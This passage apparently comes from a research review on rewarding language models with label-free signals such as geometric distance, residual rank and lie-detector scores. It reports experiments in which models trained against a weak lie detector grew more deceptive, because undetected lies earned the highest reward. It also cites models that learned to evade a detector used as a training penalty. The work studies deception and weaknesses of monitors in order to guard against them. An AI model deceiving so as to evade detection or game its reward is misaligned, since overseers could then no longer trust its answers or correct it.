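Zhang and colleagues justify the reward with an experiment on one school-level mathematics problem. They sampled 1,000 solutions, and the 913 correct ones were on average about four times closer to the centre than the 34 clearly wrong ones. But more than 90% of the solutions were correct, so the centre would lie among them. A problem that the model usually gets wrong would have been a better test.

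Training on this reward improved accuracy in most tests. After training on a mixture of reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks rose from 78.5% to 81.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 59.1% to 61.6%. The average for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 39.5% to 37.2%, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 77.6% to 67.3%. The geometric reward may not have caused the MATH-500 drop, because training with GPT-4o as the judge also lowered that score, to 65.9%.

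The paper also reports that Latent-GRPO did better than training on correct answers, but one of those comparisons looks unreliable. On the MATH dataset, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on correct answers scored 42.1%, well below the 55.6% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained the same way, so something probably went wrong in the larger model's run.

Zhang and colleagues trained for only two passes through the data, so their results don't show whether longer training would collapse. They also don't report whether distance from the centre still separated right from wrong solutions after training, which anyone using it as a detector would need to know.

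Training directly on intrinsic dimension, spectra, norms or residual rank appears to be untested, but there are reasons to expect similar problems. Residual rank tends to be low for short or repetitive text, so rewarding a low value could encourage a model to write that way. Nyoma's prompt to make lies sound natural didn't lower residual rank, but training might, because, unlike a prompt, it changes the model's weights. For anomaly scores, the closest evidence is Haselhorst and colleagues' test on one model, in which weakening the signal also made the hidden behaviour much less reliable.

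### A lie detector that chooses training data

A detector can also influence training indirectly, when it is used to choose which answers people check. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with the supervised lie detector described earlier and 65,000 scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. They simulated a careful reviewer, who saw every reply the detector flagged, and a cheap one, who saw the rest and tended to prefer lies.

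A truthful reply gets 1 point, an undetected lie gets 2 and a detected lie gets −1. If the two replies in a pair have $R_t$ and $R_d$ points, the chance of preferring the truthful one is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

An undetected lie is therefore preferred 73% of the time, and a detected one 12%. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies, trained a separate reward model on the preferences, and then used it for reinforcement learning. They did not use the detector during reinforcement learning, and they added a penalty to keep the model close to its fine-tuned version.

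Undetected deception is the share of all replies that GPT-4o judged deceptive but the detector didn't flag. When the detector had caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception was 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The largest model had only one training run, but even without it, undetected deception fell with model size when the detector had caught at least 80% of lies. Qwen models showed a similar trend when the detector had caught 90% or 99% of lies, but no clear trend at 70% or below.

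With a less sensitive detector, by contrast, deception increased. At a sensitivity of 70%, the share of deceptive replies from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30% before training to 47% after fine-tuning and 74% after reinforcement learning. The truthful reply should still have won about 70% of the comparisons, since $0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.27 = 0.70$, but undetected lies earned the highest reward, which would explain the increase. Consistent with this explanation, models tended to be more deceptive when their reward model more consistently scored undetected lies above honest replies.

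This is a reason to worry about using a label-free score in the same way. The supervised detector had an AUROC above 0.98, and when catching 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies for models above 1 billion parameters. A label-free score with an AUROC of 0.75 would have to flag about 63% of truthful replies to catch 90% of lies, assuming the scores for lies and for truthful replies are normally distributed with equal spread.

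However, false alarms may make training more expensive without making the model much less honest. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used a detector trained on different data, it flagged about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful replies at the highest sensitivity. The model trained with it was still about as honest as one trained with the better-matched detector, even when the researchers skipped the careful reviewer and penalised every flagged reply.

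### Whether the detector still works afterwards

Training might also change the hidden states so much that the old detector no longer works. In their main results, Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by running each new reply through the original model and applying the detector to those hidden states. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, they then trained new detectors on the changed models' own hidden states. This made no meaningful difference to how much deception went undetected at any detector sensitivity.

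This result is encouraging, but the training was fairly gentle. The penalty limited how far the model could move, and nothing directly rewarded it for changing its hidden states. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other experiments in which models learned to evade a detector when its score was used directly as a training penalty, though a strong enough limit on how far the model could move prevented this. Retraining the detector also requires labelled examples of lies, which label-free methods are meant to avoid.

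A developer could also apply fixed formulas such as the D-Score to an unchanged copy of the original model. Further training could then affect the score only by changing the text, because the copy would still compute the same hidden states for a given text. But the score would no longer measure the trained model's own processing. If that model had learned new facts, or learned to lie about facts the original had not learned, the copy might not show any conflict.

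Ordinary training can change a score's distribution even when no detector is involved. Yin and colleagues saw this with local intrinsic dimension. In He and colleagues' experiment, entropy also fell during training on correct answers, though more slowly than with the majority reward. Neither result shows how well the scores separated right from wrong answers afterwards. To find out, a developer would need to label a new set of the model's answers after each substantial round of training.
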